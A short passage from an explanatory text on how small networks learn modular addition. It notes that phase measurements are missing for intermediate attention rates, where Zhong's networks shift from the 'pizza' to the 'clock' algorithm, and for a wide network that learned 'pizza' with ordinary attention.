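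The theory would have to predict both quantities from the attention rate, the width and the weight decay. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured phases only for fully constant and fully ordinary attention. No one has published phase measurements for the range in between, where Zhong's networks changed from pizza to clock, or for the wide network that learned the pizza algorithm with ordinary attention.
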